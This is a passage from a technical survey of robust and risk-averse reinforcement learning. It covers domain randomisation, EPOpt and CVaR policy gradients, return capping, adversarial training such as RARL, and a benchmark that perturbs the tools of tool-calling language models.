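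These results concern the controller that is best on average, which a gradient method still has to find. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) prove in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* that gradient descent reaches the global optimum, to any chosen accuracy, if it draws enough new systems at each step. For the same computation, drawing new systems also gave better and more consistent controllers than reusing a fixed sample. The proof requires a starting controller that stabilises every system in the set, and the set's diameter can be at most $1/50{,}000$ even in the most favourable case, far less than the ranges common in robotics.

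For a fixed sample of systems, the algorithm in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) keeps the controller stabilising and lowers the average cost at every iteration, but the cost in the worst system may still rise.

Linear systems also make averaging look better in one respect. An unstable system has infinite cost, so a controller that fails to stabilise even 1% of the systems has an infinite average cost. A hopper that falls over only stops earning reward, so falling in 1% of environments has a limited effect on the average.

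### Fitting the ranges to data

Engineers often choose parameter ranges by judgement. Offline domain randomisation instead fits $\nu$ to recordings from the real system before training starts. In *DROPO* (2022), Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki replay the recorded actions in simulators with different parameters and adjust $\nu$ to maximise the likelihood of the recorded next states. For a recorded transition $(s,a,s')$, this likelihood is $\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\nu}[P_p(s'\mid s,a)]$, an average over simulators drawn from $\nu$.

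Fickinger and colleagues prove that this procedure is consistent when $\nu$ is a normal distribution. As the data grow, the mean of $\nu$ approaches the true parameter and its spread goes to zero, so in the limit the method stops randomising. Well before that, more than half of $\nu$'s probability lies near the true parameter, so the factor $M$ in the regret argument above can be replaced by 2, plus a small term for the remaining distance.

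The theorem assumes that the real system belongs to the simulator family and that the data are sufficient to identify its parameters. If the robot never slid during recording, many friction values fit equally well, and the estimate is only guaranteed to approach the set of distributions that fit the data. If the real system is outside the family, the estimate converges to the best fit within the family, which may still be a bad model for control.

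A narrow fit also does not prove that the estimate is accurate. Suppose the next state equals $p$ plus normal noise and is recorded only once. The likelihood is then highest when $\nu$ puts all its weight on the recorded value, however large the noise was.

### Where averaging fails

A rare environment has little influence on the average, as the earlier comparison of policies A and B showed. The regret bound is also weak for rare environments, since dividing by a probability of 1% multiplies $C$ by 100. To address this, EPOpt and MRPO, covered in later sections, give poor outcomes more weight. MRPO's experiments include domain randomisation as a baseline.

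Wide ranges can also reduce precision on the nominal system. Suppose a robot slides a puck towards a target one metre away, with a single push and no feedback. A push of strength $u$ moves the puck $ku$ metres, where $k$ depends on the floor and has a nominal value of 1. If $k$ is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, the push with the lowest average squared error is $u\approx 0.923$, which leaves the puck 7.7 cm short on the nominal floor. With a range of 0.9 to 1.1, it stops only 3 mm short. Lee therefore recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomising only the uncertainty that remains. Parameters that depend on each other should also be sampled jointly, because implausible combinations can teach the policy the wrong behaviour.

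The regret bound also does not cover effects that the simulators lack, such as the battery sag described earlier, because its proof assumes the real environment is one of the simulators.

### Unsafe even when every simulator is close to reality

Some tasks have a separate safety cost, for example for collisions, whose expected discounted total must stay within a budget. The obvious way to extend domain randomisation to these tasks is to keep the average cost over the simulators within the budget. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which this fails.

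An agent starts in state $s_0$, moves after one step to $s_1$ or $s_2$, and then stays there, so only its first action matters. Each step in $s_1$ brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while $s_2$ brings neither. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, reaching $s_1$ adds $\gamma/(1-\gamma)=9$ to both the return and the total cost, and the budget for that cost is 5.4.

| First action | Chance of $s_1$ in every simulator | Simulated cost | Real chance of $s_1$ | Real cost |
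|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| $a_2$ | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

In simulation, $a_1$ just meets the budget and earns more than $a_2$, so training selects it. In reality, $a_1$ exceeds the budget and only $a_2$ is safe. The simulators are identical, so no choice of $\nu$ changes this. The same construction works for any error $\varepsilon$ up to 0.25 in place of 0.1, if the budget is $9(0.5+\varepsilon)$. The overrun is $9\varepsilon$, so a better simulator makes the violation smaller but does not remove it, because the policy leaves no margin below the budget.

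SPiDR adds one. Write $W_p(s,a)$ for the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The real cost then satisfies

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\nu}\big[C_p(\pi)\big]+\gamma L\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\nu,\,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,W_p(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

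where $L$ limits how fast the expected future cost changes from one state to another. In the example, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are one unit apart and their future costs are 10 and 0, so $L=10$. The distance $W_p$ is 0.1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, which makes the correction $0.9\times10\times0.1=0.9$. The bound is 6.3 for $a_1$ and 5.4 for $a_2$. A policy that keeps the bound within the budget has to choose $a_2$.

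$W_p$ is unknown without data from the real system, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. At each step it draws a next state from each of several randomised simulators, sums the variances of the state's components across these draws, and adds a multiple of the total to the cost as a penalty. The rest of the training code stays the same. The safety theorem holds if this penalty is at least as large as the true correction. This condition can fail because the simulators can make similar predictions that are all wrong. In the counterexample the simulators are identical, so the variance comes only from randomness in each transition and contains no information about the error.

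The substitute nevertheless worked on hardware. As and colleagues trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a Go1 quadruped entirely in simulation. On both real robots, SPiDR stayed within the cost budget, while ordinary domain randomisation far exceeded it despite having met it in simulation. The added caution did not always reduce performance. The car trained with SPiDR scored higher because the one trained with ordinary domain randomisation often overshot its target. Too large a penalty, however, can exclude safe behaviour or leave no policy that meets the budget.

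### Ranges that widen during training

A policy learns little from environments in which it fails immediately. Adaptive methods therefore change $\nu$ during training. Some widen the ranges as the policy improves, a method OpenAI used in 2019 for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. Others adjust the ranges using trials on the real robot.

*HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) widens the parameter ranges for a simulated quadruped one group at a time. To pass after training on a wider range, the policy must stay up long enough and follow commands accurately enough in that range, without having become much worse in the old one. If it passes, the new range becomes the starting point for further widening. If it fails, training returns to the last saved policy and later tries a value between the last success and the failure. The policy failed on one range for motor strength at about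 4,500 iterations but later mastered a much wider one.

Training collapsed when it used the full ranges from the start, and also when the ranges could widen but not narrow again. The table gives success rates on tests beyond the normal operating range, averaged over five training runs. ADR is an earlier adaptive method.

| Training | Motor changes only | Contact changes only | All seven groups changed |
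|---|---|---|---|
| HORIZON, four groups | 69.3% | 94.5% | 36.8% |
| HORIZON, seven groups | 63.4% | 98.5% | 28.1% |
| ADR | 50.0% | 54.7% | 14.7% |

Randomising only four groups (motor strength, mass, outside disturbances and centre of mass) gave a better result on the combined test than randomising more, even though that test changed all seven. Bai and colleagues suggest that randomising more groups took up training time with variations the policy already handled well. Even the best policy failed in almost two thirds of the combined tests, which deliberately went beyond realistic conditions.

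### Language models that call tools

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies domain randomisation to language models that call software tools, such as a search function. The benchmark alters 199 single-turn tasks in 22 ways. Four change the wording of requests or tool descriptions, for example by adding typing errors. Six add confusing tools, some with the same name as the correct one. Another six give tools misleading names or misleading notes about cost and speed. The last six make the first tool call return an error, such as a timeout, to test whether the model recovers.

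They trained a model with 3 billion parameters using an existing reinforcement learning recipe and changed only the data. They replaced about 4,000 clean examples with examples each altered in one of the first 16 ways, drawn uniformly at random. A second version kept about half of the examples clean. Neither version contained tool errors. The table shows the percentage of correct calls.

| Training examples | Unaltered tasks | Wording | Confusing tools | Misleading notes | Tool errors | All altered tasks |
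|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 | 40.4 |
| Half altered | 65.8 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 29.4 | 42.6 | 46.1 |
| All altered | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 | 46.3 |

Randomisation helped most with misleading notes and did not reduce accuracy on unaltered tasks. It made no difference on confusing tools, although training included all six kinds. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of a small model, but did not train a larger one to check.

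The gain on tool errors is more surprising, because these are the only alterations that change the transition model, and training did not include them. Failures fell from 808 to 702 out of 1,194. The model gave up without a second call in about 240 cases, down from 380, but made a wrong second call in about 462, up from 428. It mainly became more likely to try again, making a second call in about 80% of cases, up from 68%. The share of second calls that were correct rose only from about 47% to 52%.

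## Training on the worst fraction of an ensemble

EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimization), the algorithm of Rajeswaran and colleagues, draws environments at random, as domain randomisation does, but it updates the policy only on the episodes with the lowest returns. Its objective is CVaR over environments:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\nu}\big[\eta(\pi_\theta,p)\ \big|\ \eta(\pi_\theta,p)\le y\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \Pr\big(\eta(\pi_\theta,p)\le y\big)=\epsilon.$$

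The threshold $y$ is the $\epsilon$-quantile, so the policy's expected return is $y$ or less in a fraction $\epsilon$ of environments. This $\epsilon$ is the same as the fraction $\alpha$ in CVaR. Setting $\epsilon$ to 1 gives ordinary domain randomisation.

### EPOpt line by line

Each iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw $N$ parameter values $p_1,\dots,p_N$ from $\nu$. Rajeswaran and colleagues used $N=240$.
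2. Run the current policy for one episode in each environment $\mathcal{M}(p_k)$ and record the trajectory $\tau_k$, the sequence of states, actions and rewards.
3. Compute the return $R(\tau_k)$ of each trajectory and find $Q_\epsilon$, the $\epsilon$-percentile of the $N$ returns.
4. Keep the trajectories with $R(\tau_k)\le Q_\epsilon$ and discard the rest. With $\epsilon=0.1$, 24 of the 240 remain.
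5. Update the policy on the remaining trajectories with an ordinary policy-gradient method, in this case TRPO.

The update needs a baseline, which is a prediction of the return. The algorithm subtracts this from the actual return, so an action counts as good only if it did better than expected. Rajeswaran and colleagues fitted a linear baseline to only the kept trajectories. Without the baseline, performance fell quickly after the switch to $\epsilon=0.1$.

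Training was also unstable if it used a small $\epsilon$ from the beginning. An untrained policy has to find good behaviour before it can repeat it, and the worst tenth of its episodes contains few examples of good behaviour. EPOpt therefore starts with $\epsilon=1$, which it kept for the first 100 of the 200 iterations in the main comparison.

### The hopper experiments

Rajeswaran and colleagues compared hopper policies trained at a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9) with an EPOpt policy trained with $\epsilon=0.1$ on masses drawn from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5. The EPOpt policy succeeded at almost every mass they tested, with almost no loss of performance.

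In a harder test, they varied four parameters at once: torso mass (from 3 to 9), ground friction (1.5 to 2.5), joint damping (1 to 4) and joint inertia (0.5 to 1.5). The table shows the returns over a grid of test environments. A 10th percentile of 414 means a tenth of the returns were 414 or less.

| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
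| Single average model | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
| $\epsilon=1$ | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| $\epsilon=0.5$ | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| $\epsilon=0.2$ | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
| $\epsilon=0.1$ | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| $\epsilon=0.05$ | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

All of the gain in the mean comes from randomisation. Moving from $\epsilon=1$ to $\epsilon=0.1$ lowers the mean by 5% and more than doubles the 10th percentile. Since a hopper that stays upright scores roughly 2,500, the $\epsilon=1$ policy probably fell in more than a quarter of the tests and the $\epsilon=0.1$ policy in less than a tenth.

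Results on the very worst tests improved much less. Halving $\epsilon$ again, to 0.05, raised the 5th percentile by only 44 points and lowered the median by 347. The MRPO paper later reran EPOpt under the name PW-DR, and the RAPO paper also includes a comparison with EPOpt.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested a policy on variation that its training ensemble left out. They fixed the torso mass at 6 during training while varying the other three parameters, then changed the mass in the tests. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training had varied the mass too. Perhaps a gait that tolerates varied friction and damping can also tolerate some added weight.

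### Correcting the ensemble with real data

If the initial distribution $\nu$ is a poor guess, EPOpt can correct it using episodes from the target, the environment in which the policy will finally run. After each training phase, the policy runs for one episode in the target. The algorithm then draws candidate parameters $p_i$ from a sampling distribution $g$ and weights each one by Bayes' rule:

$$w_i\ \propto\ \frac{\nu(p_i)}{g(p_i)}\ \prod_t P_{p_i}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

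The product is the likelihood of the recorded transitions under $p_i$, and the fraction corrects for drawing the candidates from $g$ instead of $\nu$. A normal distribution fitted to the weighted candidates becomes the new $\nu$, and training resumes.

A single episode can be very informative because it contains up to 1,000 transitions. If each transition is 1% more likely under one candidate than under another, the first candidate's weight relative to the second grows by a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000.

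Rajeswaran and colleagues tried this on a hopper whose mass and friction were far from the bulk of the initial distribution. The return passed 2,500 after 5 target episodes, and 11 were enough for a good policy. Training from random weights with TRPO directly on the target would have needed more than 20,000 episodes. These counts exclude simulated episodes, and EPOpt needs many of those.

The test was also favourable because some value of $p$ matched the target exactly. With more unknown parameters, the search over candidates requires much more computation. It can also miss the true value if that value is very unlikely under the initial distribution and $g$ does not cover it.

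### Ranking trajectories instead of environments

EPOpt's objective ranks environments by expected return, but its algorithm ranks single trajectories. A trajectory can go badly because the environment is hard or because of bad luck, and it is impossible to tell which from one trajectory per environment.

Suppose every episode in environment A returns 50, while episodes in B return 20 or 100 with equal probability. Training samples A and B equally often, with $\epsilon=0.25$. A has the lower mean return, 50 against B's 60, so the worst quarter of environments is all A, and CVaR over environments is 50. But the worst quarter of trajectories is made up of B's episodes that returned 20. EPOpt updates only on those and discards every episode from A, even though CVaR over environments depends only on A.

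An update can then improve one measure and worsen the other. If a new policy gets a steady 45 in B and still gets 50 in A, CVaR over trajectories rises from 20 to 45, while CVaR over environments falls from 50 to 45.

CVaR over trajectories cannot exceed CVaR over environments. The episodes from the worst quarter of environments make up a quarter of all episodes, and their mean return is CVaR over environments. The lowest-return quarter of all episodes cannot have a higher mean. EPOpt therefore raises a lower bound on its objective, though the bound can be loose.

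For the hopper, the bound was probably tight by the end of training. In each test environment, the 10th percentile of the EPOpt policy's returns was close to its mean return, so luck made little difference. The gap matters more in tasks with random rewards or other chance events.

### Which baseline a CVaR gradient needs

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the policy gradient for CVaR over trajectories. Let $f$ be the probability density of the return $R$ and $q$ its $\alpha$-quantile, so that

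$$\text{CVaR}=\frac1\alpha\int_{-\infty}^{q} z\,f(z)\,dz.$$

A change in the policy's weights changes both $f$ and $q$:

$$\nabla\text{CVaR}=\frac1\alpha\Big[\int_{-\infty}^{q} z\,\nabla f(z)\,dz+q\,f(q)\,\nabla q\Big].$$

The tail always has probability $\alpha$, so $\int_{-\infty}^{q}\nabla f(z)\,dz+f(q)\nabla q=0$. Using this to replace $f(q)\nabla q$ gives

$$\nabla\text{CVaR}=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-q)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\ \Big|\ R\le q\Big].$$

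The baseline must therefore be the quantile $q$. In an ordinary policy gradient, any constant baseline gives the right answer on average.

An example with single-action episodes shows how much this matters. Returns are spread evenly between 9 and 11 for action 1, and between 19 and 21 for action 2. The policy takes each action half of the time, and $\alpha=0.1$. The worst tenth of episodes all come from action 1, with returns between 9 and 9.4. The table shows the average gradient with respect to the probability of action 1.

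| Baseline | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +18.4 |
| Mean of all trajectories | 15 | −11.6 |
| Mean of the kept trajectories | 9.2 | 0 |
| Quantile $q$ (correct) | 9.4 | −0.4 |

Without a baseline, the update makes the worse action more likely simply because its returns are positive. Tamar and colleagues show that omitting the baseline can cause an arbitrarily large error.

EPOpt fits its baseline to the kept trajectories, which corresponds to the third row and produces no update here. This baseline compares bad episodes only with one another. That can still improve a policy if the episodes contain many different decisions, which may be why EPOpt worked on the hopper.

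*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) proved that the restriction on the baseline disappears if training ranks environments instead of trajectories. The policy affects the probability of a trajectory, but not the probability of drawing a particular environment. The boundary term $f(q)\nabla q$ therefore does not appear, and any baseline works, including the learned value function in PPO.

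Their algorithm, CVaR-ML, runs the policy $M$ times in each environment, ranks the environments by mean return, and keeps all the runs from the lowest fraction, including those with high returns. With enough runs, it would select A in the example above. This requires $M$ times as many runs per environment. The theorem assumes that the ranking uses the true means. With $M=1$, the selection is the same as EPOpt's, so a small $M$ does not fully remove the problem.

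### Discarded data and flat tails

With $\epsilon=0.1$, EPOpt discards 90% of its simulated episodes. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) used 400 episodes per update and in two tasks targeted the worst 1%, which leaves four episodes for each update. They proved that sampling directly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most $\alpha$ times its original value, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of episodes targeted.

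More data does not help if all the worst episodes have the same return. Suppose a robot receives 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, and succeeds in 20% of episodes. With a 10% tail, every kept trajectory has return 0 and the quantile $q$ is also 0, so the factor $R-q$ is zero and the gradient vanishes. The objective itself is flat, because CVaR over trajectories remains 0 until the success rate exceeds 90%.

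The convergence proof by Tamar and colleagues assumes continuous returns, which excludes this case. They suggested adding a little noise to discrete rewards, and saw no problem in their own Tetris experiments, which started from a partly trained policy. But a little noise restores only a small gradient. In the two-action example, the correct gradient is proportional to the spread of action 1's returns, so it would shrink from −0.4 to −0.004 if those returns ranged only from 9.99 to 10.01.

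Ranking environments makes the objective less flat. If the robot succeeds 20% of the time in every environment, CVaR over environments is 0.2 and rises with any uniform improvement. The estimate still needs enough episodes per environment. With 10, the robot fails every episode in about 11% of environments, so the lowest tenth will often contain only failures. With 20, that share falls to about 1%.

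### Blindness to success

In the two-action example, the correct gradient is the same whether action 2 returns 20 or 2,000. CVaR training ignores good strategies when their returns lie outside the tail, which Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success". They proved that this can become a deadlock when the tail is flat.

They say that a policy has a $\beta$-tail barrier if the lowest fraction $\beta$ of its returns are all equal. If $\beta>\alpha$, the probability that training escapes within $n$ updates, each using $N$ episodes, is at most

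$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $N=400$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.25$, an average of 100 episodes per batch have the barrier's return. A batch can produce a nonzero gradient only if this number falls to about 20, which has a probability of at most $e^{-32}$, or about $10^{-14}$. Otherwise the gradient is zero, the policy stays the same and the next batch comes from the same distribution. Over a million updates, the chance that the policy ever changes is at most about $10^{-8}$.

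The bound is informative only for wide barriers. With $\beta=0.06$, it allows a 92% chance of escape at each update.

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the deadlock in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard charges a random fee averaging 32 points. Their method, CeSoR, found the long path, which avoids the zone.

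| Training | Mean return | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The CVaR policy gradient learned to avoid the guard but not to reach the target. Early in training, up to half of the episodes in a batch took the long path, but none of these was among the worst 5%. After about ten updates, the worst episodes in most batches all returned −32 and the gradient was zero. A CVaR version of distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole distribution of returns, ended with the same scores.

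EPOpt's initial phase with $\epsilon=1$ might not help here. Greenberg and colleagues report that starting with an ordinary policy gradient merely steers the agent to the short path.

### Sampling harder conditions

CeSoR changes which episodes training generates, as well as which ones it uses. Its sampler uses the cross-entropy method, a technique for simulating rare events. After each batch, the sampler shifts its distribution towards the conditions found in the episodes with low returns. In the maze, these conditions are the guard's probability and average fee.

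Importance weights correct for this shift. Each weight is the original probability of the conditions divided by their new probability. A fixed share of each batch, usually 20%, still comes from the original distribution in case other conditions become difficult as the policy changes.

Meanwhile, the fraction of episodes used for the update starts at 1 and falls gradually to $\alpha$ over the first 80% of training, so successful episodes can influence the early updates. The maze required both the sampler and this schedule. With the sampler alone, training still missed the long path, and with the schedule alone, it failed to prefer the long path to the short one.

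CeSoR also did better in two other tasks, where the aim was to improve the worst 1% of episodes. In a driving game where the agent follows an erratic car, it reduced the cost of those episodes by 28%. In a task of allocating servers to user requests, their cost was 44% lower than with an ordinary policy gradient and 17% lower than with the CVaR policy gradient. The CVaR policy gradient kept eight servers running at all times, whereas CeSoR usually kept five and added more during peaks. CeSoR's average cost was only 7% higher than the ordinary policy gradient's.

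The method requires control over the training conditions. Engineers have this control when training on a simulated ensemble, because they set $p$ themselves, but they may not have it on a physical system. Greenberg and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to whole environments in an algorithm called RoML. On their continuous-control tasks, CVaR-ML, which ranks environments and discards the easier ones, failed to learn at all. RoML samples the hard environments more often without discarding any, and it consistently improved robustness.

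### Mixing in an ordinary policy

Other fixes do not require control over the environment. Experiments on them mostly involve random rewards or costs within one environment, so the results are only indirect evidence about changed dynamics.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, combine two policies:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)+(1-w(s))\,\pi^{n}(a\mid s).$$

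The policy $\pi^{n}$ maximises the average return and can learn from every stored trajectory. The CVaR gradient trains only the adjustable policy $\pi'$ and the weight $w(s)$. Because $\pi^{n}$ already reaches the target in some episodes, the lowest returns are no longer all equal.

In a version of the guarded maze, the trained mixture relied on $\pi'$ mainly near the start, where the agent has to turn towards the long path. Luo and colleagues also tested two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which earned rewards for moving away from the origin in either direction, with heavy noise on one side. Robots trained with the CVaR policy gradient stayed near the origin, while those using the mixture learned to move away from the noisy side.

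The method suits tasks in which caution matters only in some states. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) tested it on a simulated lunar lander that received an extra 70 points on average, with large random variation, for landing on the right. The cautious choice was to land on the left, which conflicted directly with maximising the average, and the mixture ended up with the average-maximising policy.

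### Capping returns

Return capping, the method that Mead and colleagues propose, keeps all trajectories but counts any return above a cap $C$ as $C$. It relies on another formula for CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}=\max_y\Big\{y-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(y-R,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The maximum occurs at the quantile $y=q$. Since $\max(y-R,0)=y-\min(R,y)$, maximising the CVaR objective for a fixed $y$ is the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}[\min(R,y)]$. If $C$ equals the $\alpha$-quantile of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises the expected return capped at $C$ also maximises CVaR.

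For the robot with a 20% success rate, a cap of 1 makes the expected capped return 0.2, and the gradient no longer vanishes.

The right cap is unknown before training, so the algorithm moves $C$ towards the current policy's quantile after each update. For the robot, that quantile is 0, and a cap of 0 would make all returns equal again. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap, such as a value slightly above the score of a policy that does nothing.

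They also made the guarded maze harder by adding a penalty for every step, so that wandering no longer had a better worst case than taking the short path. The table shows the outcome of six training runs of each method. CVaR-PPO applies PPO to the worst trajectories, much as EPOpt applies TRPO to them.

| Method | Long path | Short path | Target not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
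| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In a maze with discrete positions, CVaR-PPO did consistently find the long path, but return capping needed only about half as many steps.

The minimum cap mattered a great deal in both mazes. The theoretically correct value gave the worst results, because policies settled on the short path before they discovered the long one. A low minimum worked better. Mead and colleagues suggest that it allows exploration by initially making the length of the path irrelevant. On the lunar lander, however, a low minimum did not work reliably, so they set the minimum to the CVaR of the policy that maximises the average return. Learning that policy took 400,000 additional steps.

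### Learning from quantiles

CVaR is also the average of all the quantiles below $\alpha$. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, maximise a weighted sum of the two forms:

$$(1-\omega)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha+\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[q_\beta\big].$$

Both terms have the same value, so the objective is unchanged for any $\omega$. The benefit is that quantiles have a Bellman equation, which CVaR over whole episodes lacks. If $q(s,\beta,a)$ is the best achievable $\beta$-quantile of the return after action $a$ in state $s$, then

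$$q(s,\beta,a)=\text{Quantile}_\beta\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',u,a')\Big],\qquad u\sim U[0,1].$$

Drawing the level $u$ at random and taking that quantile at the next state gives a random return from that state. A network that predicts quantiles can therefore learn from every transition, including those in the best episodes.

Luo and Delage compared the methods on three tasks, with ten training runs each and only 20 trajectories per update, so the CVaR policy gradient learned from just two to four trajectories per update. It failed in the maze, while the combined method quickly settled on the long path. Return capping earned high returns but did not choose the long path in every run. In a lunar lander task with a noisy reward on the right, only the combined method almost always landed on the left. In a pendulum-balancing task, it was the only method that both earned high returns and consistently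 avoided a noisy region.

The maze comparison may understate how well return capping performs. Luo and Delage set the cap to the quantile of the best CVaR policy, the choice that had worked worst in Mead and colleagues' mazes. Luo and Delage also left out PPO's clipped updates, which the original version of return capping used.

No one has proved that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting policy. Reducing $\omega$ to zero during training restores the convergence guarantee of the CVaR policy gradient. That guarantee covers convergence only to a local optimum and assumes continuous returns.

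## Training against an adversary that changes the dynamics

EPOpt relies on random draws to produce hard episodes. Adversarial training replaces those draws with a second learner, the adversary, which interferes with the dynamics and receives more reward when the policy receives less. This method approximates the inner minimum of a robust MDP for robots with too many states to list in a table.

### Two learners with opposite rewards

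Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the best-known version, RARL. At each step, the policy and the adversary both observe the state. The policy $\pi$ chooses motor commands, and the adversary $\nu$ chooses forces that act on the robot's body. The policy receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$, which makes this a zero-sum game:

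$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big].$$

The algorithm alternates between the two.

1. Give both networks random weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run episodes with both networks and update the policy with TRPO, for a set number of rounds.
3. Hold the policy fixed. Run new episodes and update the adversary with TRPO on the negated rewards.
4. Return to step 2.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If training reaches one, no adversary with the same powers can push the policy's return below its equilibrium value. However, alternating updates do not always reach an equilibrium.

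RARL uses forces because a modelling error often has the same effect as an extra force. If a motor pushes a block of mass 1 with force $F$, the acceleration is $F$. If the mass is really 1.25, the acceleration is $0.8F$, as if something pushed back with $0.2F$. An adversary limited to a quarter of the motor's force can therefore imitate any block up to a third heavier or a fifth lighter. It can also imitate a heavy block at one step and a light one at the next, which no real block does, so training against it is too pessimistic in the same way as training with rectangular sets.

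Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with different random seeds. On four simulated robots, RARL's average return was higher than that of TRPO alone, even in tests without disturbances. The best single runs were closer. RARL's best run scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah against TRPO's 5,093, but 3,590 on Hopper against TRPO's 3,614. RARL policies trained at the standard mass and friction also kept more of their return when both changed. The only baseline was TRPO without disturbances, so the experiments do not show whether a learned adversary helps more than random pushes.

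The learned forces made physical sense. When the cart in a pole-balancing task stood still and the pole tilted, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the hopper's foot touched the ground, the adversary lifted it slightly, which reduced friction.

### What the adversary controls

In RARL, engineers choose where the adversary's forces act, such as on the hopper's foot. A simpler option is to let the adversary interfere with the policy's actions. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes two versions of this that Chen Tessler and colleagues proposed in 2019. The adversary occasionally replaces the policy's action with its own in the first version and perturbs every action in the second.

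Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, point out that an adversary limited to perturbing the agent's actions can imitate only some changes in dynamics. For example, it cannot push on a part of the body that no motor moves. Adversaries that control something else miss different changes.

| The adversary controls | Covers | Misses |
|---|---|---|
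| Forces on chosen body parts | Pushes, wind, moderate errors in mass or friction | Effects at other points or beyond the force limit |
| The policy's actions | Weak, faulty or imprecise motors | Changes that no motor command can imitate |
| The next state, within a small distance | Small errors of any origin | Large jumps, such as a sudden fall |
| Transition probabilities, within a KL ball | Known failures that become more frequent | Failures with zero probability in the nominal model |
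| Physical parameters, fixed for an episode | Wrong values of mass, friction or length | Gusts, shifting loads and effects the simulator lacks |

M2TD3, one of the methods in the later side-by-side comparison, uses an adversary of the last kind.

### Worst-case value targets

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) put the worst case into the value function, so the adversary does not need its own network. They modified MPO, an algorithm that learns action values and then shifts the policy towards actions with high values.

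Their version, robust MPO, collects episodes only in the nominal simulator. For each recorded state and action, it also computes the next state in three simulators with different parameters, such as three pole lengths. The value network then learns to match the target

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{k=1,2,3} Q(s'_k,a'_k),$$

where $s'_k$ is the next state in simulator $k$ and $a'_k$ is the policy's action there. The hard minimum is legitimate here, unlike the minimum over random samples discussed earlier, because the uncertainty set consists of exactly these three models. If the simulators are noisy, however, one sample from each mixes bad dynamics with bad luck.

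Robust MPO did better than the ordinary algorithm under unseen parameters in all nine simulated tasks. To check whether extra data could explain the gain, Mankowitz and colleagues gave the ordinary algorithm three times as many episodes in two tasks, pole balancing and pendulum swing-up, but this did not help. Domain randomisation over the same three simulators also did worse than robust MPO.

They attribute the advantage over domain randomisation to the adversarial target. But a "soft-robust" version, which replaces the minimum with an average, also beat domain randomisation in both tasks. Averaging involves no adversary, so something else must contribute to the advantage.

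The result also depends on which three simulators are used. Mankowitz and colleagues trained on pendulum lengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres and tested at 1.5 to 1.7 metres. Performance improved when they made the longest training length closer to the test lengths.

State-conservative policy optimisation, which Yufei Kuang and colleagues published in 2022, needs no list of altered simulators. It treats any disturbance as a small displacement of the state and uses the lowest value nearby. For a displacement of length at most $\varepsilon$,

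$$\min_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon}V(s+d)\approx V(s)-\varepsilon\,\|\nabla V(s)\|.$$

The gradient term penalises states in which a small displacement would greatly reduce the expected return, such as a hopper about to tip over. It applies this penalty even when the displacement is physically impossible.

### Updates that cycle or diverge

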